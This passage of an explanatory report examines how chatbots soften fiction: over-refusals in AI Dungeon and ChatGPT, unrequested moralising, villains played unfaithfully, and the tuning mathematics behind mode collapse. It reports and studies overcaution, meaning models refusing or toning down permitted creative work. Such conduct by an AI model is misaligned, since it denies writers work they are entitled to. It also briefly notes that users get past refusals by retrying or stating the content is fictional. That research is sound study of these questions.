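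In 2021 many of these motives were present in AI Dungeon, a game by the American company Latitude in which players typed what their characters did and a language model wrote what happened next. Paying players had access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and for a while they could create almost any story, including sexually explicit ones. Then OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual stories involving children, and it asked Latitude to act. In April Latitude introduced a filter against such stories. The filter also caught harmless text, and players shared examples such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. Latitude also said that its staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged.

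Players protested, left hostile reviews and cancelled their subscriptions. Some moved to NovelAI, a subscription service that opened in June 2021 with open-weight models and encrypted storage for stories. Others used KoboldAI, free software for running open-weight models on their own computers.

A player whose laptop set off the filter had run into an over-refusal. Someone who objected to strangers reading private stories had a privacy complaint that no change to the model's defaults would have resolved. A player who wanted sexual stories about children had run into a limit that was working as Latitude intended. Any of them might have written the same angry review and opened a NovelAI account, so the number who left doesn't measure how badly the filter worked.

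### From a workaround to a fault

The number of people who work around a default doesn't prove that the default is wrong. Ledrake also relied on numbers, and concluded from the replies to the October 2025 post that the problem was widespread. Nearly everyone who replied had agreed, and some had cancelled their subscriptions, including people who had moved to Claude or to Grok, xAI's chatbot. But satisfied users had little reason to reply, as with the complaints about Character.AI.

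Users can also be wrong about what has changed. In *Technically Love*, people often attribute shorter replies or a shift in a character's behaviour to censorship or a new model, without being sure of either. To test such a claim, someone would have to send the same request before and after the change, and few users plan for that.

The absence of workarounds is also misleading. Wijeratne and two other Wordcraft writers, Robin Sloan and Aaron Winslow, each gave up on the story they had in mind and wrote the one the tool seemed to favour. Winslow had more fun that way. None of them used a workaround, so a company that measured dissatisfaction by counting workarounds would have missed all three abandoned stories.

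Complaints in the same thread may ask for very different things. In *Censorship makes writing an adult novel with ChatGPT impossible*, a paying user asks to verify their age and write for adults. A novelist had moved a book to Sudowrite, a service for fiction writers, before the chat that contained it disappeared. Another participant posted a declaration of users' rights, which includes a demand for leniency when generated figures look youthful. A company can offer age verification and reject that demand, but only if it considers the requests separately. A user who was just as frustrated with ChatGPT replied to the declaration, objecting that no AI system can know what somebody intends.

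The way people get past a refusal doesn't reveal their intentions either. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* reports overcoming some refusals by trying again and others by stating that the content was fictitious. That statement was true, but someone using fiction as a pretext would say the same.

A company can judge whether a refusal was a mistake from the request, the reply and its own rules, without knowing the user's motive. Refusing to write the abusive father's chapter is an over-refusal even if the user asked only to see whether the chatbot would write it. If a serious novelist is refused something the rules forbid, the refusal was not a mistake, though she may have a good argument for changing the rules. The motive is more useful for choosing a remedy. Someone whose battle scene was refused needs a model that refuses more accurately, while someone whose villain keeps apologising needs one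 that follows instructions.

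## Testing whether a model softens its stories

A tester needs two rounds of stories to find out how often a chatbot writes happy endings and whether it would stop if a user asked, because user complaints don't show either. In the first round, the model gets a set of premises with no instruction about the ending, and the tester measures its default by comparing its stories with ones that people wrote from the same premises. In the second, the model gets the same premises with a plain request for a bleak ending. Any story that still ends hopefully counts as softened, and a lower share of such stories means the model is more steerable.

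Published tests more often cover the first round than the second, and many of them compare stories with different premises.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 200 premises, including the abusive father's chapter, and one story that a person wrote from each. A model also writes one story from each premise. Readers who don't know which stories the model wrote then judge whether each of the 400 stories ends with a real prospect that things will get better.

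They answer yes for 168 of the 200 model stories and 110 of the 200 human ones, or 84% and 55%. The gap is 29 percentage points. A different 200 premises would give a somewhat different gap, and the company can estimate how different from the standard error:

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.044

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 20 to 38 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. (The formula treats the two sets of stories as unrelated. Because each model story shares a premise with a human one, a calculation based on the pairs would usually give a slightly narrower interval.)

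The interval accounts for chance but not for how the human stories were chosen. If they came from a horror magazine, the gap would be wide however the model behaved. The 29-point gap also compares the model with these particular writers rather than with what users want. Many of the chatbot users Gupta and colleagues studied asked for happy endings, so a company might reasonably keep a default that is more hopeful than the average human story.

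In the second round, the company adds an instruction to each premise that nothing at the end should suggest things will improve. Suppose the readers still find hope in 24 of the 200 stories, or 12%. This model has a very hopeful default but follows directions fairly well. A competitor's model might end only 60% of its stories hopefully by default, but still end 30% hopefully when told not to. It would look better in the first round, but the novelist would have more trouble getting an ending without hope from it.

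Reading errors matter more in the second round. If readers mistake one bleak ending in ten for a hopeful one, they will report that about 12% of endings are hopeful even when the true figure is 2%. The company can measure this error by mixing in bleak stories by human authors and seeing how often readers call those endings hopeful. It should also count refusals separately, since a model that refused the darkest premises would otherwise seem to follow instructions more often than it does.

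### Comparisons with human stories

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the published study closest to the first round. It collected 200 stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction and used a model to infer a writing prompt for each. Eight models, GPT-4o-mini and seven open-weight ones, then wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts. A classifier labelled each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites, including two relevant to softening: whether the story resolves the character's fate, and whether the character changes noticeably.

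Most human stories left the protagonist's fate open, while most model stories settled it. The models' protagonists were also more likely to change. The novelist wants a father who never changes, in a chapter that ends in silence, so she would be working against both tendencies. Brei and colleagues' example of change is a character who starts out sad and ends up joyful, but the category would also include a father who grows crueller, so it doesn't measure how hopeful a story is.

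The design may have exaggerated the difference in endings. The models were told to write a "complete short story", which encourages a settled ending. The human stories were also longer, averaging about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with roughly 560 to 1,030 for the models, and a longer story has more room for unanswered questions.

The classifier also got the ending wrong in 22 of 100 stories that people had already labelled, mostly by missing settled endings. If it missed them equally often in human and model stories, the true gap is larger than reported. If it missed more of them in the human stories, the true gap could be smaller.

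The same research shows why one story per premise is too few. The open-weight models answered each prompt three times, and the ending got the same label every time for only 3% of the prompts. Some of this variation may come from the classifier. Even so, a tester who generates the father's chapter once and finds him repentant has learned little about what the model will write next time.

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, studied how characters get along rather than how stories end. They compared about 250 science-fiction stories from each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with 168 human-written ones from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. A program divided each story into short passages and recorded a tie between any two characters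 who appeared in the same passage. A tie counted as 1 if the passages the two characters shared were positive on average, and as −1 otherwise.

The average tie was 0.66 in GPT-4o's stories, between 0.24 and 0.37 in the other models' stories, and −0.06 in the human-written ones. This means that about 83% of the ties in an average GPT-4o story were positive, compared with 47% in an average human story.

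This is a large difference, but the method measures the mood of scenes more directly than relationships, so two loyal friends on a sinking ship would probably get a negative tie. The human and model stories also had different premises, and old science fiction has its own conventions. Nonaka and Perry also dropped stories with fewer than ten characters or with too few ties between them. This removed 87 of the 255 human stories but apparently very few of the models', so the remaining human stories may not be typical.

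A tester can learn what a model's default stories look like without comparing them with human ones. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o-mini for a 1,500-word "potential" story from each of 236 countries, 50 times per country. Most of the 11,800 stories had the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds that the community is losing touch with its traditions, and puts things right by organising an event. In a story for Ghana, young villagers are absorbed in their smartphones until the protagonist holds a festival and teaches them the old dances. In the Norwegian stories, girls meet forest spirits who warn them of a threat to the village. Romance was almost absent, and real-world conflicts were sanitised.

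People given the same prompt might also have written about festivals, since a national story lends itself to heritage and local colour, though probably not this often. The prompt asked for nothing dark, so the stories aren't softened in the strict sense. Still, they suggest that a user who wants conflict from this model will have to ask for it.

### Endings that are easy to guess

A story can also disappoint because the reader sees the ending coming. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Spoiler Alert*. Starting a tenth of the way through a story, they stopped after each sentence and had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, write 100 possible endings based on the text so far. A smaller model then compared each one with the actual ending. If 85 of the 100 were wrong, the story scored 0.85 at that point.

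Sui and colleagues applied this measure to stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur fiction, and stories by ten models that did well on a creative-writing benchmark. They also recorded the benchmark judge's scores for each group.

| Stories | Wrong guesses, whole story | Wrong guesses, last fifth | Judge's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 77% | 61% | 78.6 |
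| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 69% | 31% | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 66% | 38% | 45.8 |
| Ten leading models | 63% | 22% | 81.9 |

Over the whole story, the models are only slightly more predictable than the amateurs, but the difference is much larger near the end. By the last fifth, most guesses about a model's story are right, while most guesses about a *New Yorker* story are still wrong. This could be partly because a language model makes the guesses, and it may predict another model's habits more easily than a human author's. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity. They used Qwen models only for evaluation, but models from different companies could still share habits.

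Human readers gave the measure some support. Five annotators rated the tension in six model stories, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the model's scores. With only six stories, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. The judging model agreed with the majority of human readers 68% of the time on whether a guessed ending matched the real one. Two human readers agreed about 71% of the time, so the task was hard for people too.

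A story can be predictable without being softened. A tragedy, for example, can reveal its ending on the first page. The father's chapter might be quite predictable, because a reader soon understands that he will never see what he has done, and much of its force comes from watching him fail to see it. A tester who measured darkness by the number of wrong guesses would give this chapter a low score, even though it does what the novelist asked.

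The results are still relevant to softening, because a model that resolves uncertainty quickly will have trouble with stories that depend on leaving things open. But this tendency isn't fixed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 first wrote a detailed plan based on the structure of a published story, their endings became harder to guess.

### Why a model shouldn't grade the stories

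The last column of the table shows a problem with automating these tests. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, scored each story on 22 qualities, including prose, emotional complexity and adherence to instructions. It rated the ten models' stories about three points higher than those from *The New Yorker*.

Sui and colleagues find it implausible that a model writing in a single pass has surpassed professional authors whose stories went through months of revision and competitive selection. They also point to earlier studies in which human readers preferred the professionals. A magazine's reputation doesn't prove that every reader would prefer its stories, and someone who wanted a brisk genre story might prefer the model's. But the judge's ranking is a reason not to treat its score as a measure of literary quality.

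The judge has some use, since it ranked the three groups of human stories in the expected order, with professionals well ahead of curated amateurs, and uncurated amateurs last. It seems to detect clumsy writing but overrate fluent, complete stories that follow instructions. None of its 22 criteria directly covers tension.

Judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested reward models, which companies use to score replies during training, on pairs of stories where one was known to be better. The reward models picked the better story more often when a model had written both than when a person had written the better one and a model the worse one. Many of them ranked a weaker model story above a stronger human one. The human story was always the better one in the mixed pairs, so the test could not detect a bias towards human writing.

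For the invented audit, a single quality score would be a bad substitute for the readers' question about endings. A judge biased towards tidy resolutions might score a softened chapter higher than a faithful one. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) likewise recommend measuring individual features of stories instead of looking for one benchmark of narrative quality in their survey of the field, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*. A model can help with a narrow question, such as whether the father apologises. The company would still need people to label a sample of both human-written and model-written stories to see whether the judge makes more mistakes on one kind than the other.

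### Asking for something the model may resist

Tests of the second round need instructions that a story can clearly break. *Narrative Landscape* (2026) gave GPT-5 descriptions of different kinds of writer, including a hopeful one and one whose stories expose futility. These descriptions set a mood but leave the outcome open, so it can be hard to tell whether a story has followed them. An instruction that the father never apologises is easier to test, because a reader can check whether he does.

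Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, looked for softening in 24 writing conversations with Google's gemini-3-flash-preview. They combined four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with six topics that ranged from serial killers to making breakfast. In each session, they sent the model several prepared messages. One asked for a hero who realises that lying was the only way to save the day, to see whether the model would add an unrequested moral. Another asked it to rewrite a character's dialogue in slang, to see whether it would tone the language down.

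The three researchers judged the results themselves, by majority vote. They found unrequested moralising in six of the 24 sessions, or 25%, and toned-down language in five, or 21%. With so few sessions, the 95% interval for moralising runs from about 12% to 45%. The researchers agreed fairly well about tone but less about moralising, perhaps because it is hard to tell a story's theme from a lecture.

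The model moralised in five of 12 sessions on harmless topics but in only one of 12 on sensitive ones. One would expect the opposite if it added morals mainly as a safety measure. Li and colleagues suggest that it wrote more cautiously and briefly about sensitive subjects and so had less opportunity to comment. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives testers a reason to include ordinary domestic premises in an audit, because testing only premises about murder and abuse could miss much of the moralising.

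Half of the folktale sessions had toned-down language, compared with at most 17% for any other form. The user had asked for internet slang, so the model was following the conventions of the folktale over a direct instruction, though slang may reasonably seem out of place in that form.

### The villain test

The largest of these tests of steerability concerns characters instead of endings. In November 2025 Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark that measures how faithfully a model can play heroes and villains. The scenes came from CoSER, an existing dataset based on well-known books. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels and labelled their traits:

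- Moral paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
- Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have personal failings or use questionable methods.
- Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm.
- Villains set out to hurt people or cause chaos, like Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*.

The test set has 200 characters from each level, 800 in all. Each model was told that it was an expert actor and given a character's profile and a scene to continue. Since the profile describes the character, a model that makes a cruel king considerate is not following instructions.

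A model judge then listed every moment when the character acted out of keeping with the profile and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The final score was

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

Here D is the sum of the severity ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term is meant to adjust for length, since longer performances offer more chances to go wrong.

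Across all models, the average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Every model whose results Yi and colleagues describe individually scored lower on egoists than on flawed-but-good characters, and the overall pattern was the same whether the prompt used the first or the third person. Turning on a model's reasoning mode didn't help.

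Under the formula, each point of severity lowers the score by at least half a point, so the 0.43-point drop from flawed-but-good characters to egoists amounts to less than one extra point of severity per character, which is a single minor lapse. The bonus for speaking could also account for some of the drop, since a character who speaks three fewer times loses 0.45 points. If egoists and villains talk less than heroes, they would score lower even with equally good performances.

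In one of the paper's examples, Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, played two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, and the judge deducted 5, 4, 4 and 3 points. Each character lost 8 points. The formula scores characters separately, so Maeve gets 0.5 and Erawan 0.6 before the speaking bonus, which are very poor but possible scores. The example can seem not to fit the formula if all 16 points are assigned to one character. With D at 16 and Dₘ at 5, the score before the bonus would be −3.5, and the character would have to speak 41 times to reach that model's average villain score of 2.53.

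The paper also reports an average "penalty" for each trait and character but doesn't explain the scale. If the penalty were D, the villain with the highest penalty, 3.88, would have an average score of at least 2.67, which is above the average for all villains. The penalty might instead be the average severity of a single lapse, but the lowest figure for a character is 0.28, and severity ratings start at 1. The penalties are therefore useful only for comparing traits and characters with one another.

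### Is safety tuning to blame?

Yi and colleagues conclude that safety tuning keeps models from playing villains convincingly. Their main evidence is that negative traits had the highest average penalty, 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains' traits, "hypocritical" and "deceitful" drew some of the highest penalties, and companies do train their models to be honest. They also note that Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked in the lower half for villains despite being at or near the top of a leaderboard for general conversation.

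The study can't establish this, because it never compares the same model before and after safety tuning. Models from different companies differ in size, training data and much else, and any of these differences could explain a low rank.

The ranking only weakly supports the explanation. xAI has promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, so if the strength of safety tuning determined the order, grok-4 should have scored noticeably higher for villains than Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.5. It scored 2.54, and claude-sonnet-4.5 scored 2.56. deepseek-v3 and qwen3-max had the two lowest scores, while a later DeepSeek model came second.

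Most of the decline came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, and villains scored only 0.09 lower than egoists. This also fits the theory poorly, because safety training concentrates on serious harm, so one might expect models to have more trouble with murderous characters than with selfish ones. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that companies train models to be helpful as well as harmless, and that selfishness conflicts with helpfulness. The cause would then be a trained personality more than any specific safeguard against dangerous content.

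The figures for individual traits also show a less clear pattern than the averages. "Loyal" had a penalty of 3.43 among paragons and 3.74 among villains, while "cruel" had a penalty of 3.33 among villains. Playing a loyal character faithfully was therefore at least as hard as playing a cruel one, though nobody trains chatbots to avoid loyalty. Each character has several traits, so a loyal villain's penalty may come from the other traits, but the same applies to the penalties for cruelty and deceit.

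Villains may simply be harder to play. To portray a manipulator, a model has to keep track of what she wants, what she pretends to want, and what the other characters believe, while an honest hero can just say what he thinks. In the scene with Maeve and Erawan, Maeve gave away a valuable secret and then snarled, and Erawan shoved her. Claude hadn't made either of them kind, but the judge objected that two subtle schemers had turned into brawlers. Some openly aggressive villains, including the violent Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, had among the lowest penalties, but others who were just as violent had among the highest, so aggression alone doesn't make a villain easy to play.

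This matters for the novelist because her father isn't openly monstrous. A model could leave out all remorse and still spoil the chapter by making him rant. That version would pass a test that checked only for apologies or hopeful endings.

### Later tests with villains

Companies have since replaced the leading models in Moral RolePlay, so its rankings no longer show which chatbot plays the best villain. Later research has found the same general pattern. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, created profiles for 211 characters, half of them moral and half immoral, and had five open-weight models play them. About half of the characters came from existing films and series, and the rest were new. All five models did worse with immoral characters, both in interviews and in longer scenes with several characters. The character's fame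 and the format of the profile made little consistent difference.

The interview scores are the weaker evidence because one of their five components rates how well the model controls toxicity, so a model may lose points for making a villain sound villainous. The scores for longer scenes don't have this component, and in them the gap between moral and immoral characters ranged from about 6 to 9 points. The highest average for any model with moral characters was 45.

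Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morals while keeping the basic personal details. Making moral characters immoral lowered one model's score by 22 points, while making immoral ones moral raised it by only 3. The 22-point drop is far larger than that model's original gap of 8 points, so the rewrite probably changed something besides morality, perhaps the profile's coherence.

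Their most useful experiment tested a model after supervised tuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies, and again after a later stage of alignment training. Yi and colleagues lacked this comparison. The score gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. Overall scores rose for both groups, so the later training didn't make the model worse at playing villains in every respect. But the part of the score for faithfulness to the character fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral characters, while rising slightly for moral ones.

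This is much better evidence that alignment training can make villains less faithful, though the model already had a sizeable gap before the later stage began. A stage of alignment training also changes many things at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the safety training was the cause.

A model can also be too committed to playing a villain. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had models play a menacing character in a game and told them to stay threatening but respect any signal that the player was uncomfortable. Another model played a wide range of users in eight-turn conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to fail by stepping out of character. The open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B-it, tended to stay in character and override the player's signals.

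Ghate and colleagues searched for situations that would cause failures, so their results don't show how often either kind of failure would happen in ordinary use. Based on their results, a test of menace alone would rank the open-weight models above Claude Haiku 4.5, but a player who had asked the villain to stop might prefer Claude Haiku 4.5 because it broke character.

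## Tracing softening and sameness to their causes in training

Jun and colleagues' comparison points to alignment training as a cause of unfaithful villains, but a company that wants to stop the softening needs to know what in that training causes it. Loosening the rules on dark material will do little for the abusive father's chapter if raters are rewarding whatever is familiar, and a more varied style won't keep him unrepentant if the training penalises dark material. The mathematics of tuning helps to separate such causes, because each should leave a different pattern in the finished stories.

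### What tuning maximises

During tuning, the model earns reward for replies that score well and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage. The penalty keeps it from drifting into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. In the standard form, which Song gives, training looks for the model π with the highest average value of

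r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the request, y is a reply, and r(x, y) is the reward for that reply. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the reply, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model does. Averaged over the model's own replies, the logarithm of π/π_ref is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

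This problem has an exact solution. For a single request, r equals β · log(exp(r/β)), so both terms fit into one logarithm, and the quantity to maximise becomes

−β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The products π_ref · exp(r/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, π*. The quantity then equals β · log Z minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is to make π equal to π*:

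π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Tuning therefore multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If one reply's reward is β higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 2.72. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, is designed to reach the same solution, though real training only approaches it.

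Training can turn a modest majority preference among raters into a near-uniform default in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a version of the father's chapter in which he repents, and the reference model writes each version half the time. A reward model typically learns to score the repentant version higher by the logarithm of the odds, log(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 1, the tuned model would write that version 60% of the time, matching the raters. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the share to 98%, so users would almost never get the version that 40% of raters preferred unless they asked for it.

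### A reward for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to typicality bias, the raters' taste for familiar text. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Even a perfect reward model would faithfully pass this bias on. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

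r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

The first term is the reply's real merit. The second is its familiarity, which the paper measures by the base model's probability, since a base model assigns high probability to text that resembles its training data. The paper treats the base model as the reference, although in practice the reference has often already had some tuning. α measures how much raters care about familiarity, and ε is noise that depends only on the request, so it cancels out.

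When this reward goes into the solution above, exp(α · log π_ref / β) becomes π_ref to the power α/β. Combined with the π_ref that was already there, this gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If raters favour familiarity at all, the exponent is greater than 1, and every gap between likely and unlikely replies widens. The merit term would still dominate for a sum with one right answer, but many replies to a request for a story may be about equally good, so the merit term cancels and the choice among them depends on familiarity.

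Suppose the reference model ends the father's chapter hopefully 50% of the time, ambiguously 30% and bleakly 20%, and that raters think all three endings equally good. If α/β is 2, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives about 78% hopeful, 17% ambiguous and 5% bleak. Bleak endings have fallen from 20% to 5%, although raters thought them as good as the others.

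This example treats each type of ending as a single reply, but the exponent applies to each complete text, and there are many ways to write a hopeful ending. If the hopeful 50% consisted of 50 different chapters at 1% each, the ambiguous 30% of 30 chapters at 1% each, and the bleak 20% of two stock chapters at 10% each, the two bleak chapters would have about 96% of the probability after cubing. A taste for familiarity favours stock writing, and it favours hope only if the hopeful endings are the more stock ones. It therefore explains the ticking clock better than it explains the father's remorse.

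### Familiarity or cheerfulness

Raters might instead prefer hopeful endings because they are pleasant. If a hopeful ending earns a bonus of β and nothing else differs, its probability is multiplied by about 2.72 before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. The original shares of 50, 30 and 20% become about 73, 16 and 11%. A company that looked only at the share of hopeful endings could hardly tell this effect from that of familiarity.

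The two causes have different effects when the premise usually leads to an unhappy ending. The table adds a horror premise, for which the reference model's proportions are reversed, and another possible cause, a penalty of β for bleak endings. All the figures are invented or follow from the formula, and some don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Percentage hopeful / ambiguous / bleak | Father's chapter | Horror premise |
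|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50 / 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 / 50 |
| Taste for familiarity (α/β = 2) | 78 / 17 / 5 | 5 / 17 / 78 |
| Bonus for hopeful endings | 73 / 16 / 11 | 40 / 22 / 37 |
| Penalty for bleak endings | 57 / 34 / 8 | 29 / 44 / 27 |

A preference for familiarity makes common endings more common, so it makes the horror story bleaker, whereas a bonus for hope doubles the share of hopeful endings even where they were rare. The bonus leaves the ratio of ambiguous to bleak endings unchanged, at 3 to 2 for the father's chapter, while the penalty leaves the ratio of hopeful to ambiguous endings unchanged.

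A company that keeps a copy of its model from before tuning could run this comparison itself. The results would be messier than those in the table, because several causes can act together. For the father's chapter, a preference for familiarity and a bonus for hope would together make about 91% of the endings hopeful.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each chatbot reply's correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

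Under the standard model of paired choices, an α of 0.57 means that raters should prefer a reply about 64% of the time if its words are on average 2.72 times as probable as the other reply's. This bias is moderate, but tuning can amplify it.

However, equally correct replies can differ in quality. The more probable reply may also be clearer or better organised, so some of the estimated bias could be sound judgement by raters. It is also odd to hold correctness constant for a story, where a rater can hardly mark the father's silence at dinner as right or wrong.

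The 0.57 also can't go directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, while the exponent applies to the probability of the whole reply. The result also depends on each company's β. Their evidence supports the direction of the effect, but the α/β of 2 in the example is an illustration, and the real figure for any chatbot could be much smaller.

### The model that always ended with a wedding

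OpenAI accidentally produced a much purer case of rewarded cheerfulness. According to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay widely shared on the forum LessWrong, researchers there tuned a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model then steered the story to a wedding party, usually by plausible steps. At least once, it inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

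Familiarity can't explain this, because most text doesn't continue with a wedding. The sentiment model apparently scored weddings highest, whatever the request. The account is second-hand and includes no figures, but it fits the formula, in which the reference model's habits hardly matter when differences in reward are large compared with β. Companies now tune on broader judgements than sentiment, so the push towards happy endings is probably weaker in current chatbots.

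The essay was mainly about a different model, text-davinci-002, which gave nearly the same answer to some questions every time. The essay's original title attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of tuning with a reward model that produced InstructGPT. Conjecture later added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. OpenAI had trained it to imitate selected examples. The observations are still valid, but they are evidence that training by imitation can also make a model's answers less varied.

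### The same model before and after tuning

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it, at two model sizes.

The first task, unrelated to taste in stories, was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own tuned version chose it most of the time. The base models spread their choices much more evenly, but 7 was still their most common answer. This is the pattern expected if tuning amplifies a slight existing preference.

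West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that always searched the most likely hiding place. The larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time and Meta's tuned version only 31%. Raters seem unlikely to have taught the model a favourite hiding place, so tuning probably teaches a model to commit to its most likely answer, a habit that carries over to tasks nobody rated. The reward doesn't discourage this, because it scores one reply at a time, and a rater who likes a story about a repentant father can't tell that the model's earlier stories had one too.

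The test closest to fiction used four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, people compared 15 poems in pairs, five from the larger base model and five from each of two tuned versions. In separate sets of comparisons, readers judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

| Contests won, out of four | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
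|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3, tuned by another group | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem has neurotransmitters going "insane", while a tuned model's poem calls coffee "a soothing friend". The base model won all four contests for originality, which would happen only about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally original. It won none of the four for pleasantness, but this is much weaker evidence, since an equally pleasant base model would win none about one time in five.

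The readers' preferences are better evidence about the cause. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. So when people choose the poem they like better, they tend to reward pleasantness and give no credit for originality. This supports the explanation that raters favour cheerful, or at least agreeable, writing as well as familiar writing. But the poems covered only four topics, and a reader who enjoys a soothing poem about coffee might still want a bleak chapter about an abusive father.

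### When the variety disappears

If Zhang and colleagues are right about preference data, a model should lose variety when it learns from preferences. They tested this on Tulu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Each version wrote several poems from the same opening line. A separate program turned each poem into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the diversity score was 100% minus the average similarity between poems.

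The base model scored 45.4% for variety. Its score fell to 20.8% after supervised tuning on example replies, then to 10.8% after preference tuning with DPO. Preference tuning roughly halved the remaining variety, as the argument predicts, but about 70% of the total fall happened earlier, during supervised tuning.

The theory can account for some of this, since the people or models that write example replies may favour the familiar as much as raters do. Part of the base model's score may also come from poems that wandered off the subject, and losing that kind of variety does no harm. Even so, a company that corrected only its preference data would leave most of this model's loss of variety in place.

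*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a comparison in which some model families lost the most variety during supervised tuning and others during DPO. It also cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on the variety of replies to general instructions.

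In their own research, from September 2026, they challenge the idea that imitation must narrow a model. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. In the father's chapter, two endings from the reference model are of the same type with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. After sharpening changes the proportions to 78, 17 and 5%, the probability is 0.64. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's probability by the same probability for the people it should imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and one below 1 means it is too varied. If the reference proportions were the human ones, the ratio here would be 1.7.

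They show that the expected ratio after training on a limited set of examples is

1 + (V + B² + 2 · p · b) / C

C is the chance that two human answers match, and V is how much the result varies between training runs. The vector b is the model's average error for each possible answer, B² is the sum of the squares of those errors, and p · b is the sum of the errors weighted by the human probabilities p. V and B² can only make the model more repetitive, but p · b can make it less repetitive, because it is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers. For example, if human endings were split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three types, a model that started by writing each type a third of the time would be too varied.

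Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small chatbots on survey responses. Three started out too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, some models started above 1 and others below, and both groups moved towards it.

They didn't test fiction, and a survey answer is far simpler than a chapter. But their result changes how to interpret the fall in Tulu's score during imitation, because a model that imitates well becomes as varied as its examples. If those examples come from a few writers following one style guide, or from another chatbot, the model will be narrow because the examples are. More data of the same kind won't help, and Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of biased preferences persist however much preference data a company collects.

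### Habits that belong to one company's models

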